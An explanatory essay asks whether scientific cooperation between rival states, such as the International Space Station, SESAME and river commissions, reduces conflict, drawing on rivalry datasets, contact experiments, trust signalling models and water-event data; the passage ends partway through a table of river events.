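# Does scientific cooperation between rival states reduce conflict?

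## What counts as scientific cooperation between rivals, and as less conflict?

Scientific cooperation between rival states is research, measurement or technical work that two hostile governments do together or let their scientists do together. American and Soviet scientists met to discuss nuclear weapons throughout the Cold War. Israel and Iran both belong to a laboratory in Jordan. India and Pakistan signed a treaty in 1960 that divided the rivers of the Indus basin and set up a joint commission to oversee it. Governments and scientists often defend such work for its political effect as well as its results, arguing that countries become less likely to fight when their experts solve problems together.

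The claim that scientific cooperation reduces conflict is hard to check because both terms are vague. "Cooperation" can mean a single conference or a particle accelerator with a dozen owners, and "less conflict" can mean anything from a more polite tone to the end of a conflict that has lasted generations.

### Science diplomacy

Most discussion of the subject starts from the Royal Society's *New frontiers in science diplomacy* (2010). The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, produced it with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society in the United States, after a meeting in June 2009 of almost 200 ministers, diplomats, scientists and others. The two bodies divided science diplomacy, the use of science in relations between states, into three parts:

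- **Science in diplomacy** is scientific advice to the people who make foreign policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, is the usual example.
- **Diplomacy for science** is diplomatic work that makes research possible, such as the negotiations behind ITER, an experimental fusion reactor too expensive for any one country.
- **Science for diplomacy** is joint research that states undertake partly to improve relations between them.

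The claim that scientific cooperation reduces conflict concerns "science for diplomacy". Under this term, the Royal Society and the AAAS listed cooperation agreements, new institutions such as the European physics laboratory CERN, scholarships, science festivals and "track two" diplomacy, meaning unofficial talks between people who have access to their governments but do not speak for them. They were optimistic because they believed that scientific values are the same everywhere and that science therefore gives people from hostile countries a non-ideological place to meet.

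Fifteen years later, the same two bodies had lost much of that optimism. In the Royal Society's *Science diplomacy in an era of disruption* (2025), they replaced the three parts with two, "science impacting diplomacy" and "diplomacy impacting science". They said they did this because people mixed up the three similar names and many activities fit more than one. More importantly, they now described science diplomacy as a tool that states use to pursue their own objectives and that can serve rivalry as easily as cooperation. They also doubted that all countries share the same research values, and objected to the habit of applying the term to any international meeting, arguing that such broad use makes it meaningless.

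Robinson, Adamson and colleagues (2025), in *Can science diplomacy keep up with a world in crisis?*, argued that the new framework flattens the realities of power and politics. Participants in a 2023 meeting that prepared the revision had still found the old framework's three parts useful, according to the Royal Society's roundtable summary, *Science diplomacy – 15 years on*. The old framework is better for questions about conflict, because only its "science for diplomacy" category singles out the activity whose effect on peace is in dispute. The new framework puts joint research that improves relations in the same category as expert advice to negotiators. It puts track two talks in the other category, along with research agreements that governments sign to please each other.

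### Rivals, and the projects that join them

Two states are rivals when they have a lasting hostile relationship and each treats the other as a likely military opponent. In *Tracking the Evolution of Conflict*, Goertz, Diehl and colleagues (2023) distinguish severe rivalries from lesser ones. In a severe rivalry, unresolved issues lead to frequent and intense violence, each government plans its foreign policy around the other, and both expect this to continue. Lesser rivals are also hostile and have unresolved issues, but they clash only occasionally. Greece and Turkey, for example, count as rivals over Cyprus and the Aegean even though years go by without a clash.

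The number of rivalries depends on how strictly one defines them. *War and Peace in International Rivalry* (Diehl and Goertz) identifies 1,166 since 1816 but labels only 63 "enduring", including those between the United States and the Soviet Union, India and Pakistan, and Israel and its Arab neighbours. *The New Rivalry Dataset* (Klein, Goertz and Diehl, 2006) later added criteria beyond the number of disputes within a given time.

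Goertz and colleagues insist that a rivalry is a relationship between governments. Major American banks lent large sums to communist countries while the Cold War continued. Similarly, two groups of researchers can become close friends while their defence ministries' plans stay the same, so friendship among scientists is not in itself evidence that a rivalry has softened.

The projects differ in how easily a state can leave or end them. Some manage a shared resource. The states along a river measure its flow and divide its water, often through a standing body called a river basin organisation, and neither can stop sharing the river. Others run a shared facility, such as the International Space Station or SESAME, the laboratory in Jordan whose synchrotron produces intense light for research. A member that leaves loses equipment it may be unable to replace. Exchanging data, such as weather readings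 or disease samples, is much cheaper, and a government can stop it overnight. Personal exchange covers study visits, fellowships and gatherings such as the Pugwash conferences, where scientists have discussed nuclear weapons since 1957 as individuals rather than national delegates. It needs little money but depends on visas, and the Royal Society's 2010 report describes how new American and British travel rules after September 2001 severely limited visits, particularly from Islamic countries. The survival of a river commission through a war is therefore weak evidence that a fellowship programme would survive one.

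### A ladder of results

People who disagree about whether cooperation "works" often have different results in mind. The possible results form a ladder, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The project survives periods of political tension.
2. Officials gain a channel: through the project, people in one government can reach people in the other when ordinary routes are closed.
3. The two governments handle a crisis better than they otherwise would have.
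4. Militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, become rarer.
5. The rivalry ends.

Rüland (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Science Diplomacy between Adversarial States*, found that scholars tend to count science for diplomacy as effective when it reopens communication between states on very bad terms. She used that standard to choose her own case, an American–Cuban collaboration on marine conservation that had lasted more than ten years and had helped, at least to some extent, to connect policymakers in the two countries. Her online search for cases that met the standard turned up only a few. Even these give little evidence about stronger measures of reduced conflict, since a government can have a channel and not use it, or use it and still send warships.

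The International Space Station shows that rivals can keep cooperating while their relations worsen. The United States and Russia run it with Europe, Japan and Canada, and American and Russian crews kept flying together after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 (Fortune, 2025). In July 2025 the head of Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, said he had agreed with NASA's acting administrator to keep the station running until 2028. AFP's *Russian space chief says agreed with NASA on ISS cooperation until 2028* (2025), which reported this, also described an almost complete breakdown in relations between the two countries. In November 2026 the agencies renewed their agreement to carry each other's crew members, with the aim of keeping the station operating safely, according to AiF's *«Роскосмос» и NASA продлили соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС* (2026).

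The International Space Station survived, and it gave officials a channel, though a limited one, since the 2025 meeting of the two space agencies' heads was the first since 2018. The record is worse on more demanding measures of reduced conflict. More than twenty years of shared work in orbit did not stop Moscow from starting a war that set it against Washington, and the rivalry is no nearer its end. Relations might have been worse without the station, but one case cannot settle that, so researchers look for patterns across many cases.

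### How researchers measure conflict

The usual unit of conflict is the militarised interstate dispute. The standard list is the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, which covers 1816 to 2014. Its coders group related incidents into one dispute and grade each state's most hostile act on a five-point scale: no military action, threat of force, display of force, use of force, war. The grades are based on a longer list of actions. A University of Alabama codebook (2023) for a revised version of these data has separate entries for threats to blockade or to occupy territory, shows of force, alerts, nuclear alerts and mobilisation.

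To study how disputes relate to other factors, such as treaties, most researchers use the dyad-year, which is one pair of states observed for one year. Ten states form 45 pairs, so twenty years of data on them make 900 dyad-years. For each dyad-year, researchers record whether a dispute occurred and whether the pair had, say, a joint river commission. They then compare the share of dyad-years with a dispute when the pair had a commission to the share when it had none.

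Including thousands of pairs like Belize and Namibia, which have never had much occasion to fight, would make any comparison look peaceful. Goertz and colleagues therefore keep only the 2,631 pairs whose governments had significant and continuing dealings with each other. Disputes with many participants must also be split into opposing pairs. The roughly 300 disputes that the Correlates of War Project lists for 1993 to 2001 become more than 500 when split this way. For earlier years the project did not systematically record which state acted against which, so researchers must either assume that every state on one side confronted every state on the other or go back to the historical record.

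A plain count also treats unequal events as equal. If a patrol boat seizes a foreign trawler and the other government only protests, the most hostile act is a use of force, as it is when two armies exchange fire. Goertz and colleagues multiply the two states' hostility grades, so the trawler seizure scores 4 × 1 = 4 and the exchange of fire 4 × 4 = 16. For disputes without deaths, they then convert the products to a scale from 0 to 90. Disputes with deaths start at 100, and each tenfold increase in the number killed adds roughly 23 points, so a dispute with a thousand deaths scores 170 and one with a million about 240.

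Disputes still measure only fighting and the threat of it. The peace researcher Johan Galtung drew the classic distinction in 1969 between negative peace, the absence of physical violence, and positive peace, which for Galtung meant the absence of social injustice. Students of interstate relations have narrowed the second term to a relationship in which neither side any longer expects to fight. Peace scales put both ideas on one line. Goertz and colleagues use five categories, each with a baseline on a "barometer" that runs from 0 to 1,000:

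| Category | What the relationship is like | Baseline | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe rivalry | Frequent, intense violence over unresolved issues | 750 | India–Pakistan since 1947 |
| Lesser rivalry | Isolated clashes, with threat and enmity persisting | 500 | Colombia–Venezuela, 1900–1982 |
| Negative peace | Little or no fighting, but war still conceivable | 250 | Egypt–Israel after 1989 |
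| Warm peace | Force unthinkable, institutions to settle disputes | 0 | United States–United Kingdom after 1941 |
| Security community | Shared identity and closely integrated policy | 0 | Members of the European Union |

Each dispute raises a pair's score above its baseline by up to 249 points. The effect fades over three years for rivals, two years for pairs at negative peace and one year for pairs in the friendlier categories. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the American–Cuban score was 835, made up of 750 for the severe rivalry and 85 for the crisis.

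This arrangement separates the top two rungs of the ladder. India and Pakistan had a lull in their confrontations from 2006 to 2008, but their score never fell below 750, because the issues behind the rivalry remained and military preparations went on. Egypt and Israel, by contrast, moved from severe rivalry in 1979 to negative peace in 1989, after the Camp David Accords and a peace treaty, and had only a few brief confrontations afterwards. Fewer than one relationship in a hundred changes category in a given year, which would give an average pair less than a one-in-ten chance of changing over a decade. A scientific project that has run for ten years without ending a rivalry has therefore failed to produce a change that rarely happens in that time anyway.

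Scored event data capture smaller changes in relations. Human coders or computer programs identify in news reports what one government did to another and give each act a number, strongly negative for an attack and positive for a concession or an offer of aid. The monthly or yearly total shows whether relations are warming long before any category changes. *An ontology of peace* applies a related idea within a single country, combining conflict and cooperation events in Colombia from 1993 to 2012 into one measure. These data can mislead studies of science diplomacy because a new research agreement is itself a friendly act, so it raises the score on the day it is signed. A careless analyst will then conclude that scientific cooperation improved relations, even if nothing else changed.

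### Three possible answers

Suppose the measurements are sound and pairs of states that do science together turn out to fight less. Three explanations remain open.

Cooperation may cause peace by building trust, providing better information or giving both states something valuable to lose. If it does, we would expect projects to begin while the two states are still hostile, and disputes to then fall by more than they do between similar rivals without a project.

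Peace may cause cooperation, if leaders decide to mend relations and then look for something harmless to sign. The Royal Society and the AAAS acknowledged in 2010 that states have long used science agreements to symbolise improving relations, and their examples fit this order of events. The first bilateral treaty between the United States and Libya in 2004 was scientific, and came after Libya had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Goertz and colleagues put the easing of the American–Chinese rivalry, from severe to lesser, in 1972. The two countries signed a science and technology agreement in 1979, their first agreement after Washington recognised the People's Republic. A researcher who compared dyad-years with and without such agreements would find less fighting where they existed, but only because of a selection effect, in which the states that signed them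 already differed from those that did not. The first two explanations can also both be true of one pair of states, if a thaw lets a project start and the project then helps the thaw to last.

Scientific cooperation and conflict may also exist side by side with little effect on each other. Olšáková and Robinson, writing after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, call it a myth that science is a synonym for peace. They note that during the Cold War, science and technology were at the forefront of the superpowers' rivalry and central to their search for détente. Long trends can also make unconnected things look connected. Diehl, Goertz and Gallegos (2021), in *Peace data*, found that rivalries became less common and security communities more common between 1900 and 2015. International research grew enormously over the same period, so research and peace would be correlated even if neither had affected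 the other.

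## How could working together on science make conflict less likely?

If scientific cooperation causes peace, work done in a laboratory or at a river gauge must somehow influence the few people who decide whether to send troops. Scholars have proposed several ways this could happen. Each relies on a different assumption and would leave different evidence in the historical record, so it matters which one a project's defenders have in mind.

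### Spillover

The oldest proposal is that cooperation in a technical field spreads to political and military questions. David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political theorist who worked in Britain, made the case for this in *A Working Peace System* (1943). He distrusted plans for world government, which required states to give up sovereignty all at once. He thought it would be easier to start with needs that no state could meet alone, such as shipping, aviation or disease control, and to create an international agency for each. As people came to rely on these agencies, frontiers would matter less to them and governments would have less to fight over. This approach became known as functionalism.

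In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), the American political scientist Ernst Haas developed a theory of how one step in cooperation leads to the next. According to Niemann and Schmitter's *Neofunctionalism* (2009), Haas and Leon Lindberg were responding to the European Coal and Steel Community and the European Economic Community. France, West Germany and four other countries had put their coal and steel under a common authority. But a common market in steel works badly while each country sets its own freight rates and taxes, which creates pressure to coordinate those too. Companies, unions and officials who gain from the common authority start lobbying it instead of their own governments. Political leaders end up bargaining over matters nobody had meant to include.

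Spillover therefore requires a technical problem that is hard to solve without moving into neighbouring fields, and politically influential groups that gain from the move. A shared synchrotron hardly meets the first condition, since physicists can use the same machine for decades without their governments needing to cooperate in other fields, such as trade. A shared river meets it better, because managing it involves power stations, farming and flood control. Even then, spillover can stall. The encyclopedia entry *International Integration* explains that governments pursuing a limited aim may strengthen central institutions without intending to, and that what they learn from this can either reinforce the trend or stop it.

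If technical cooperation spills over into politics, it should come before political cooperation, and the later talks should draw on people or institutions from the earlier project. Two cases partly fit this pattern. Ide's *Environmental Peacemaking and Environmental Peacebuilding in International Politics* describes how Turkish and Syrian cooperation on flood prevention encouraged joint hydroelectric projects. Israel and Jordan coordinated over water in the 1980s, and in the peace talks of the 1990s their negotiators often turned to water when other issues were stuck. But in both cases, relations between the governments had to improve before the cooperation could intensify. Relations between Turkey and Syria then collapsed when civil war broke out in Syria in 2011. In these cases, spillover seems to have helped a reconciliation that leaders had already chosen.

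The European example is also weaker evidence than it looks. When France and West Germany pooled their coal and steel, Germany had been defeated and divided, and both countries depended on American protection against the Soviet Union, so their military rivalry was already fading. In *International Integration*, Haas (1961) considered whether techniques developed in Luxembourg and Brussels could be used in Accra, Bangkok or Cairo. He thought countries without independent interest groups were poor candidates, because nobody there could supply the pressure the theory relies on. Many rivalries involve at least one such country. Events in Europe soon went against the theory too. In 1965 Charles de Gaulle, the French president, kept French ministers away from the Community's meetings for months to resist a transfer of power, and Niemann and Schmitter place the theory's best years before then.

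### Personal contact

Another argument is that scientists who work with foreigners come to like them, and so become less hostile to their countries. The psychologist Gordon Allport gave the classic version in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), writing about race relations in the United States. He thought contact would help only if it was between equals who were cooperating towards a common goal with the support of the authorities. A well-run joint laboratory meets these conditions about as well as any form of contact does.

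But for contact between scientists to prevent a war, their goodwill toward foreign colleagues must extend to the rival nation as a whole, then spread to people who never met those colleagues, and finally affect what a government does. Psychologists and economists have tested the early steps thoroughly but have hardly tested the last one.

The evidence that contact between groups reduces prejudice is weaker than it long seemed. Pettigrew and Tropp (2006), in *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory*, pooled 515 studies and found that contact typically reduces prejudice, and that the improvement typically extends to the other group as a whole. The average effect was about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread). But most of these studies compared people who had contact with people who did not. Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned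 since Pettigrew and Tropp*, pointed out that only 5% of the studies were experiments, and that less prejudiced people may be more likely to seek out contact. The same selection effect complicates comparisons between states with and without science agreements.

Paluck, Green and Green kept only the 27 experiments that assigned contact at random and measured the results at least a day later. The average reduction in prejudice was still 0.39 standard deviations, and 0.25 for ethnic, racial, religious and immigrant groups, which are the closest parallel to hostile nations. But the larger experiments found weaker effects, and the three with analysis plans published in advance averaged only 0.016. None of the experiments on ethnic or racial contact included anyone over 25, so almost none of their participants were old enough to run a laboratory.

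*Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) combined 41 preregistered experiments with 39,623 participants, counting only the main outcomes that researchers had committed in advance to measure. The average effect of contact was 0.08 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of a group who would accept someone from the other side as a neighbour from 50% to about 54%. In-person programmes that met all four of Allport's conditions did no better. *Reducing Prejudice* (Clochard, 2026) found a larger effect of 0.29 across 61 experiments on in-person contact, but only 0.15 among those that were preregistered. The lower figures are more trustworthy because registration makes it harder to leave out a disappointing result or switch to a more flattering measure.

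The longest experiments give little reason to expect that years in a shared laboratory would achieve more than these programmes, half of which lasted an hour or less. Lowe describes an experiment in which the Norwegian army randomly assigned recruits to shared rooms for eight weeks, with equal rank, common tasks and officers enforcing cooperation. Living with ethnic minorities improved recruits' opinion of immigrants' work ethic, but not their view of whether immigrants made Norway a better place to live. Hungarian schools randomised their seating plans, which gave children hundreds of hours beside classmates of another ethnic group, but researchers detected no effect on friendships or discrimination.

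The kind of work scientists do together may matter more than how many hours they spend on it. In an Indian factory experiment by Ghosh, which Lowe also reviews, Hindus' attitudes to Muslims improved only on mixed teams whose members had to coordinate continuously, but mixing also lowered those teams' output. If the same holds for science, building an instrument together should improve attitudes more than exchanging data sets, but it will also be more frustrating.

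#### Does the goodwill reach strangers?

Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, tested whether playing football together improved relations between the two groups. The players were Christians whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes, and many Christians in the area believed that their Muslim neighbours had been complicit. Mousa randomly assigned them to all-Christian teams or to teams with three Muslim players for a two-month league. Christians with Muslim teammates were 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship prize, and six months later they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims. They had made friends, but their view of Muslims they had never met stayed about the same. They were not detectably more likely to attend a mixed social event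 or to use a voucher at a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul, and they blamed Muslim civilians for Christian suffering as much as the other players did.

The result was bleaker in Kaduna, a Nigerian city with a history of riots between Christians and Muslims. *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?* (Scacco and Warren 2018) describes an experiment that randomly assigned some of 849 young men to mixed or single-religion computer classes for 16 weeks. The classes did not change prejudice. Men in mixed classes discriminated less than men in single-religion classes, but only because the single-religion classes made their members discriminate more than men who took no class. For science policy, this suggests that bringing researchers together may matter less than avoiding training them in national isolation.

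Another Nigerian experiment points the other way. *How contact can promote societal change amid conflict* (Grady, Wolfe and colleagues, 2023) studied farming and herding communities that had fought deadly clashes within the previous year. In ten of 15 sites, a committee drawn equally from both sides received about $27,000 to spend on projects that both could use, including a new well at each site. After 18 months, random samples of residents at these sites, most of whom had never sat on a committee, had friendlier attitudes to the other side and felt safer than people in the five comparison sites. They also mixed more in the markets, but they gave no more in a cooperation game played with real money. The researchers suggest that the goodwill spread because the projects lasted a long time and everyone could see them. The finding needs repeating, because 15 sites is a small sample and all four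 researchers worked for Mercy Corps, the aid organisation that ran the programme.

Lowe and Clochard disagree about how far the effects of contact generally extend beyond the people met. Lowe compared outcomes within the same experiments and found that effects on attitudes to the whole group were 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations smaller than effects that included the people met, although only about a dozen experiments allowed the comparison. Clochard found that contact improved both. Even if Clochard is right, the Nigerian result may not carry over to scientific projects. The Nigerian villages were a few miles apart and their residents could watch the well being built, whereas few citizens of a rival state ever see a particle accelerator, and fewer know who built it.

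Good evidence that contact reduced a conflict between states would show that researchers' views of the rival country changed, not just their views of their co-authors, and that this change then reached officials or voters.

### Expert advice

Scientists can affect policy without changing anyone's feelings if governments rely on their judgement. Peter Haas, Ernst Haas's son, developed this idea in the journal *International Organization* between 1989 and 1992. He described what he called epistemic communities, which are networks of experts in several countries who share methods and policy aims and whom governments consult. When a government faces a problem it does not understand, it turns to specialists. Specialists in other countries were trained in similar methods and reached similar conclusions, so their governments receive similar advice, and policies converge without one state having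 to persuade another.

Peter Haas's main case was the Mediterranean Action Plan, a 1975 agreement to control pollution. Governments had disagreed about whether pollution was a serious problem and who caused it. Marine scientists and ecologists then gained posts and influence in national ministries, and Haas found that the countries where they had the most influence became the plan's strongest supporters. This fits the theory, and it is hard to explain by a general improvement in relations, which would have affected all ministries alike.

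However, policy converged on pollution and not on the rivalries around the sea. Israel and Syria both joined, yet their forces fought each other in Lebanon in 1982. Expert influence depends on leaders being unsure what they want, and these leaders were unsure about sewage and fertiliser but quite sure about the Golan Heights. The theory is more promising for technical questions within a military rivalry, such as whether instruments can detect a secret nuclear test, which is why its supporters emphasise networks like Pugwash so much. Even on these questions, a government has to believe that its own experts have not simply adopted the other side's position.

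### Messages and information

A joint project also gives people in rival states a reason to stay in contact. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, and that reliable communication in a crisis helps them avoid it. During the Cuban Missile Crisis the following year, official messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and in 1963 the two governments installed a direct line. When embassies have closed, scientific contacts can serve as a cruder substitute for official channels. They can prevent fighting this way only if the crisis comes at least partly from misunderstanding, the scientists can reach decision-makers, and both governments believe the messages they pass on. Evidence of this would be a dated message that went through the project when other routes were shut,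 and a decision that changed as a result.

Scientific cooperation can also make conflict less likely by giving rival states better information about each other, even if neither uses it to send a message. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when both would be better off agreeing to the eventual settlement without a war. One answer is that each state knows its own strength and determination better than its rival does and has a reason to exaggerate them, so both may expect to win. Joint measurements can narrow this disagreement if they concern something that matters militarily and neither side can fake them. Records from seismic stations that distinguish earthquakes from underground nuclear tests are an example. We would expect such measurements to make each side's estimates of the other more accurate and to reduce the number of disputes that begin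 with a false alarm.

Most joint science, such as work on protein crystallography, reveals little about a rival's army. Even accurate information about the army may not make war less likely, because it may show that the rival is weaker than it seemed. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that a state growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, and sharing data does not remove the fear this creates.

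### Dependence

Some joint projects might restrain governments by giving them something to lose. Two states that need each other's equipment, data or money should think harder before starting a fight that could cut off their access. This argument is much older than science diplomacy, and its best-known modern treatment is *Power and Interdependence* (1977) by Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye. For the restraint to work, the loss must be large compared with what is at stake in the dispute, both sides must feel it, and it must fall on people who influence the decision. Losing a joint astronomy project, for example, would rarely deter a leader considering a war over territory.

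Dependence can also make promises more believable. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* models two leaders who must each convince the other that they will not cheat. In the model, when companies under strong competitive pressure spend heavily in expectation of cooperation, leaders who intend to cooperate can reveal this simply by saying so. Scientific projects seldom attract private money on that scale, which may be one reason trade is the more common example.

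If dependence restrains states, we should find governments holding back in a dispute to protect the project, or at least discussing its loss when weighing their options. Russia and the United States have exempted the International Space Station from their quarrel, but this shows only that a project can survive a dispute, which is weaker evidence than restraint in the dispute itself. Ide's review of environmental cooperation likewise found that interdependence plays a limited role between governments. It found a larger role for gains in understanding and trust and, to a lesser degree, for building institutions.

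### Trust as a belief

The most common justification for joint science, and usually the vaguest, is that it builds trust. The political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust precisely. In his theory, a state is trustworthy if it would rather cooperate with another state than take advantage of that state's cooperation, and trust is the other state's estimate of how likely this is. Evidence can raise or lower that estimate, and a state can trust a rival without feeling any warmth toward it.

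Suppose one government thinks there is a 0.4 probability that its rival is trustworthy and a 0.6 probability that it is hostile. It proposes a cheap project, such as an annual conference. Trustworthy states would join with probability 0.9, and hostile ones with probability 0.85, since a conference costs them nothing. If the rival joins, the new belief comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

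- Chance that the rival is trustworthy and joins: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36
- Chance that the rival is hostile and joins: 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51
- Belief after it joins: 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.51) ≈ 0.41

The government has learned almost nothing from the conference. Now suppose that joining the project requires a sacrifice, perhaps opening military laboratories to foreign inspectors. Trustworthy states join with probability 0.7 and hostile ones with probability 0.1. If the rival joins, the government should raise its probability that the rival is trustworthy from 0.4 to 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.06), or about 0.82.

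How far the belief moves depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. The ratio is 0.9 to 0.85, or about 1.06, for the conference and 7 for the costly project. It would take about 34 conferences to move the belief as far as the one costly project, even if each were independent evidence. They aren't independent, because a hostile government that has found one conference harmless will find the next one harmless too. This is why two rivals can publish many papers together and exchange many visits yet remain just as suspicious of each other.

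A refusal is also informative. If the rival turns down the costly project, the belief falls from 0.4 to about 0.18. A proposal that tests intentions can therefore make relations worse, and diplomats who want to avoid that will prefer proposals that don't test them.

Whether a government acts on greater trust in its rival depends on what it risks by doing so. Suppose that pulling troops back from a border gains it 1 if the rival is trustworthy and loses it 2 if the rival is hostile. Pulling back is then worthwhile only if the government puts the probability that the rival is trustworthy above two-thirds, so it would withdraw at 0.82 but not at 0.41. If this mechanism is at work, officials' private assessments of the rival's intentions should shift soon after the rival accepts a major sacrifice, and military policy should change afterwards.

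Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argued that such signals are possible only if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks for mutual cooperation. Otherwise, untrustworthy states would make the same gestures. Kydd applied the theory to the end of the Cold War. In 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, announced a cut of 500,000 troops, which a government planning to attack Western Europe would have been unlikely to make. Few scientific projects require a comparable sacrifice. But in *Overcoming Mistrust*, Kydd (2000) presented a model in which trust grows from small initial gestures. A modest first project can be worthwhile if it carries some real risk and larger ones follow.

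Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, tested some of this in a laboratory by having participants act as states in Kydd's game. They found strong support for the direction of the predicted effects. It is less clear whether cabinets revise their beliefs as readily, since a minister who has spent a career distrusting a rival may explain away even a concession that required a large sacrifice.

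Wheeler (2008), drawing on the philosopher Martin Hollis, doubts that Kydd is describing trust at all. He argues that a purely self-interested actor will always exploit others when it benefits from doing so, so real trust requires a willingness to give up some advantage. E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* presents the contrasting view of former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak that leaders protect their states' interests regardless of their feelings, and should look for agreements that suit both sides. If Barak is right, a river commission can work even if the two governments expect the worst of each other, and whether the commission builds trust does not matter.

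### How cooperation can make matters worse

The signalling calculation is based on the assumption that hostile states are less keen to join than trustworthy ones. Often they are keener, because a project offers something they want. If trustworthy states join with probability 0.6 and hostile ones with probability 0.8, a rival's acceptance should lower the estimated probability that it is trustworthy from 0.4 to 0.33.

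| Project | Trustworthy states join | Hostile states join | Belief if the rival joins | Belief if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap conference | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Costly openness | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Access to useful technology | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

Technology is usually what a state stands to gain from scientific cooperation. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s for peaceful purposes, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974, which spurred Pakistan's weapons programme. Neither supplier was India's rival, but civilian research can unintentionally feed a conflict in this way, and the same could happen with joint work on AI.

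Exchanges can also give cover for spying. A visiting researcher has a legitimate reason to tour laboratories, ask questions and meet specialists, and an intelligence service can use that access with or without the researcher's consent. Suspicion of spying does damage even when it is wrong. If one government arrests another's scientists, a project meant to reduce tension creates a new dispute.

The prestige that a government gains from scientific cooperation is harder to measure. A government that has attacked its neighbour can point to its place in an international laboratory as proof that it is still respectable. E-International Relations' *The Technocratic Legacies of International Organisations* describes how nineteenth-century talk of impartial experts bringing nations together helped to legitimise imperialism. Friendly relations between a stronger and a weaker side may also lower the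 pressure to settle the grievance that divides them. Reimer and Sengupta (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of the "Ironic" Effects of Intergroup Contact*, examined 98 studies of disadvantaged groups, with 213,085 members, and found, as they had predicted, that contact was on average associated with weaker support for social change. Ide (2020), in *Beware the Dark Side of Environmental Peacebuilding*, warns more generally that cooperative environmental projects can erode peace.

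Finally, the dependence that is supposed to restrain both sides can give one of them leverage. Keohane and Nye stressed that when two states depend on each other unequally, the one that needs the relationship less gains power over the other. In February 2022, after the United States announced sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, the head of Roscosmos publicly asked who would stop the space station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation ended. Russian spacecraft were then keeping the station in its orbit. Russia did not carry out the implied threat, but a state that fears such threats will want to rely less on its partner, the opposite of what the project's founders hoped for.

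### The realist objection

Realists, who think states compete for security because they cannot rely on anyone else to protect them, doubt that scientific cooperation affects the disputes that cause wars. In their view, states cooperate on science because little is at stake. Stanley Hoffmann argued in the 1960s that integration would advance in economic and technical matters but stop at diplomacy and defence, where governments would rather keep control than share a gain. Joseph Grieco later argued that a state may refuse a deal that benefits it if its rival would gain more, since the rival could use the difference to build military strength. If realists are right, a long record of successful joint projects would show only which subjects the two governments consider harmless.

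Critics of functionalism who are not realists make a related point. *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?* argues that Mitrany's theory remains relevant but puts too much faith in common needs and ends up suggesting that experts can settle political conflicts by debate. Experts can measure how much water a river carries, for example, but their expertise can't settle which of two governments deserves it.

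Functionalists reply that the line between technical and security questions shifts. Coal and steel were the raw materials of war in 1950, and Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister who proposed pooling them, said the purpose was to make war between France and Germany materially impossible. Functionalists also argue that quiet cooperation can help even if it does not soften a rivalry at its worst, as long as it leaves behind people, data and institutions that leaders can use once they want to negotiate. Ide found some support for this in the Turkish–Syrian case, where academic and civil society networks from earlier, low-level cooperation were highly useful when the two governments sought better relations in the early 2000s.

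That reply leaves the decision to reconcile with political leaders, whose reasons may have nothing to do with science. Historians can check its narrower claim that people or institutions from the quiet years took part in the later settlement and did something there that newcomers could not have done as quickly.

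## Do river treaties reduce armed disputes, and do they help rivals reconcile?

Rivers offer the best statistical evidence on whether technical cooperation prevents fighting, because few other kinds of cooperation between states provide enough cases to compare. Governments have signed over 650 freshwater agreements since 1948 and set up more than 120 basin organisations, according to Turgul, McCracken and colleagues (2024), in *Reflections on transboundary water conflict and cooperation trends*. Many of the agreements require engineers from both countries to measure a river and exchange their readings. States that share a river also have real reasons to quarrel, so if shared measurements and regular meetings can prevent clashes, they should do so between these states.

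Researchers have reached conflicting results. Some find far fewer armed disputes where treaties are strong. Others find that treaties make states more cooperative but no less hostile, and one analysis found more armed disputes among members of river organisations. The results differ mainly because the researchers compared different groups of states and counted different things.

### Friendly and hostile events

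The best-known data come from the Basins at Risk project at Oregon State University. Yoffe, Wolf and Giordano, in *Conflict and Cooperation over International Freshwater Resources*, searched news databases, histories and older event collections for every report from 1948 to 1999 of governments cooperating or quarrelling over a shared river. They found 1,831 events and scored each from −7 (a declaration of war over water) to +7 (two states uniting over water).

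| Score | Kind of event | Number |
|---|---|---|
| −7 | Declaration of war | 0 |
| −6 | Extensive acts of war | 21 |
| −5 | Small military acts | 16 |
| −4 | Hostile political or military moves | 6 |
| −3 | Hostile diplomatic or economic moves | 50 |
| −2 and −1 | Hostile words | 414 |
| 0 | Neutral | 96 |
| +1 and +2 | Friendly words | 628 |
| +3 | Cultural or scientific agreement | 170 |
| +4 | Economic, technological or industrial agreement | 266 |
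| +5 | Military or strategic support | 7 |
| +6 | Freshwater treaty | 157 |
| +7 | Unification | 0 |

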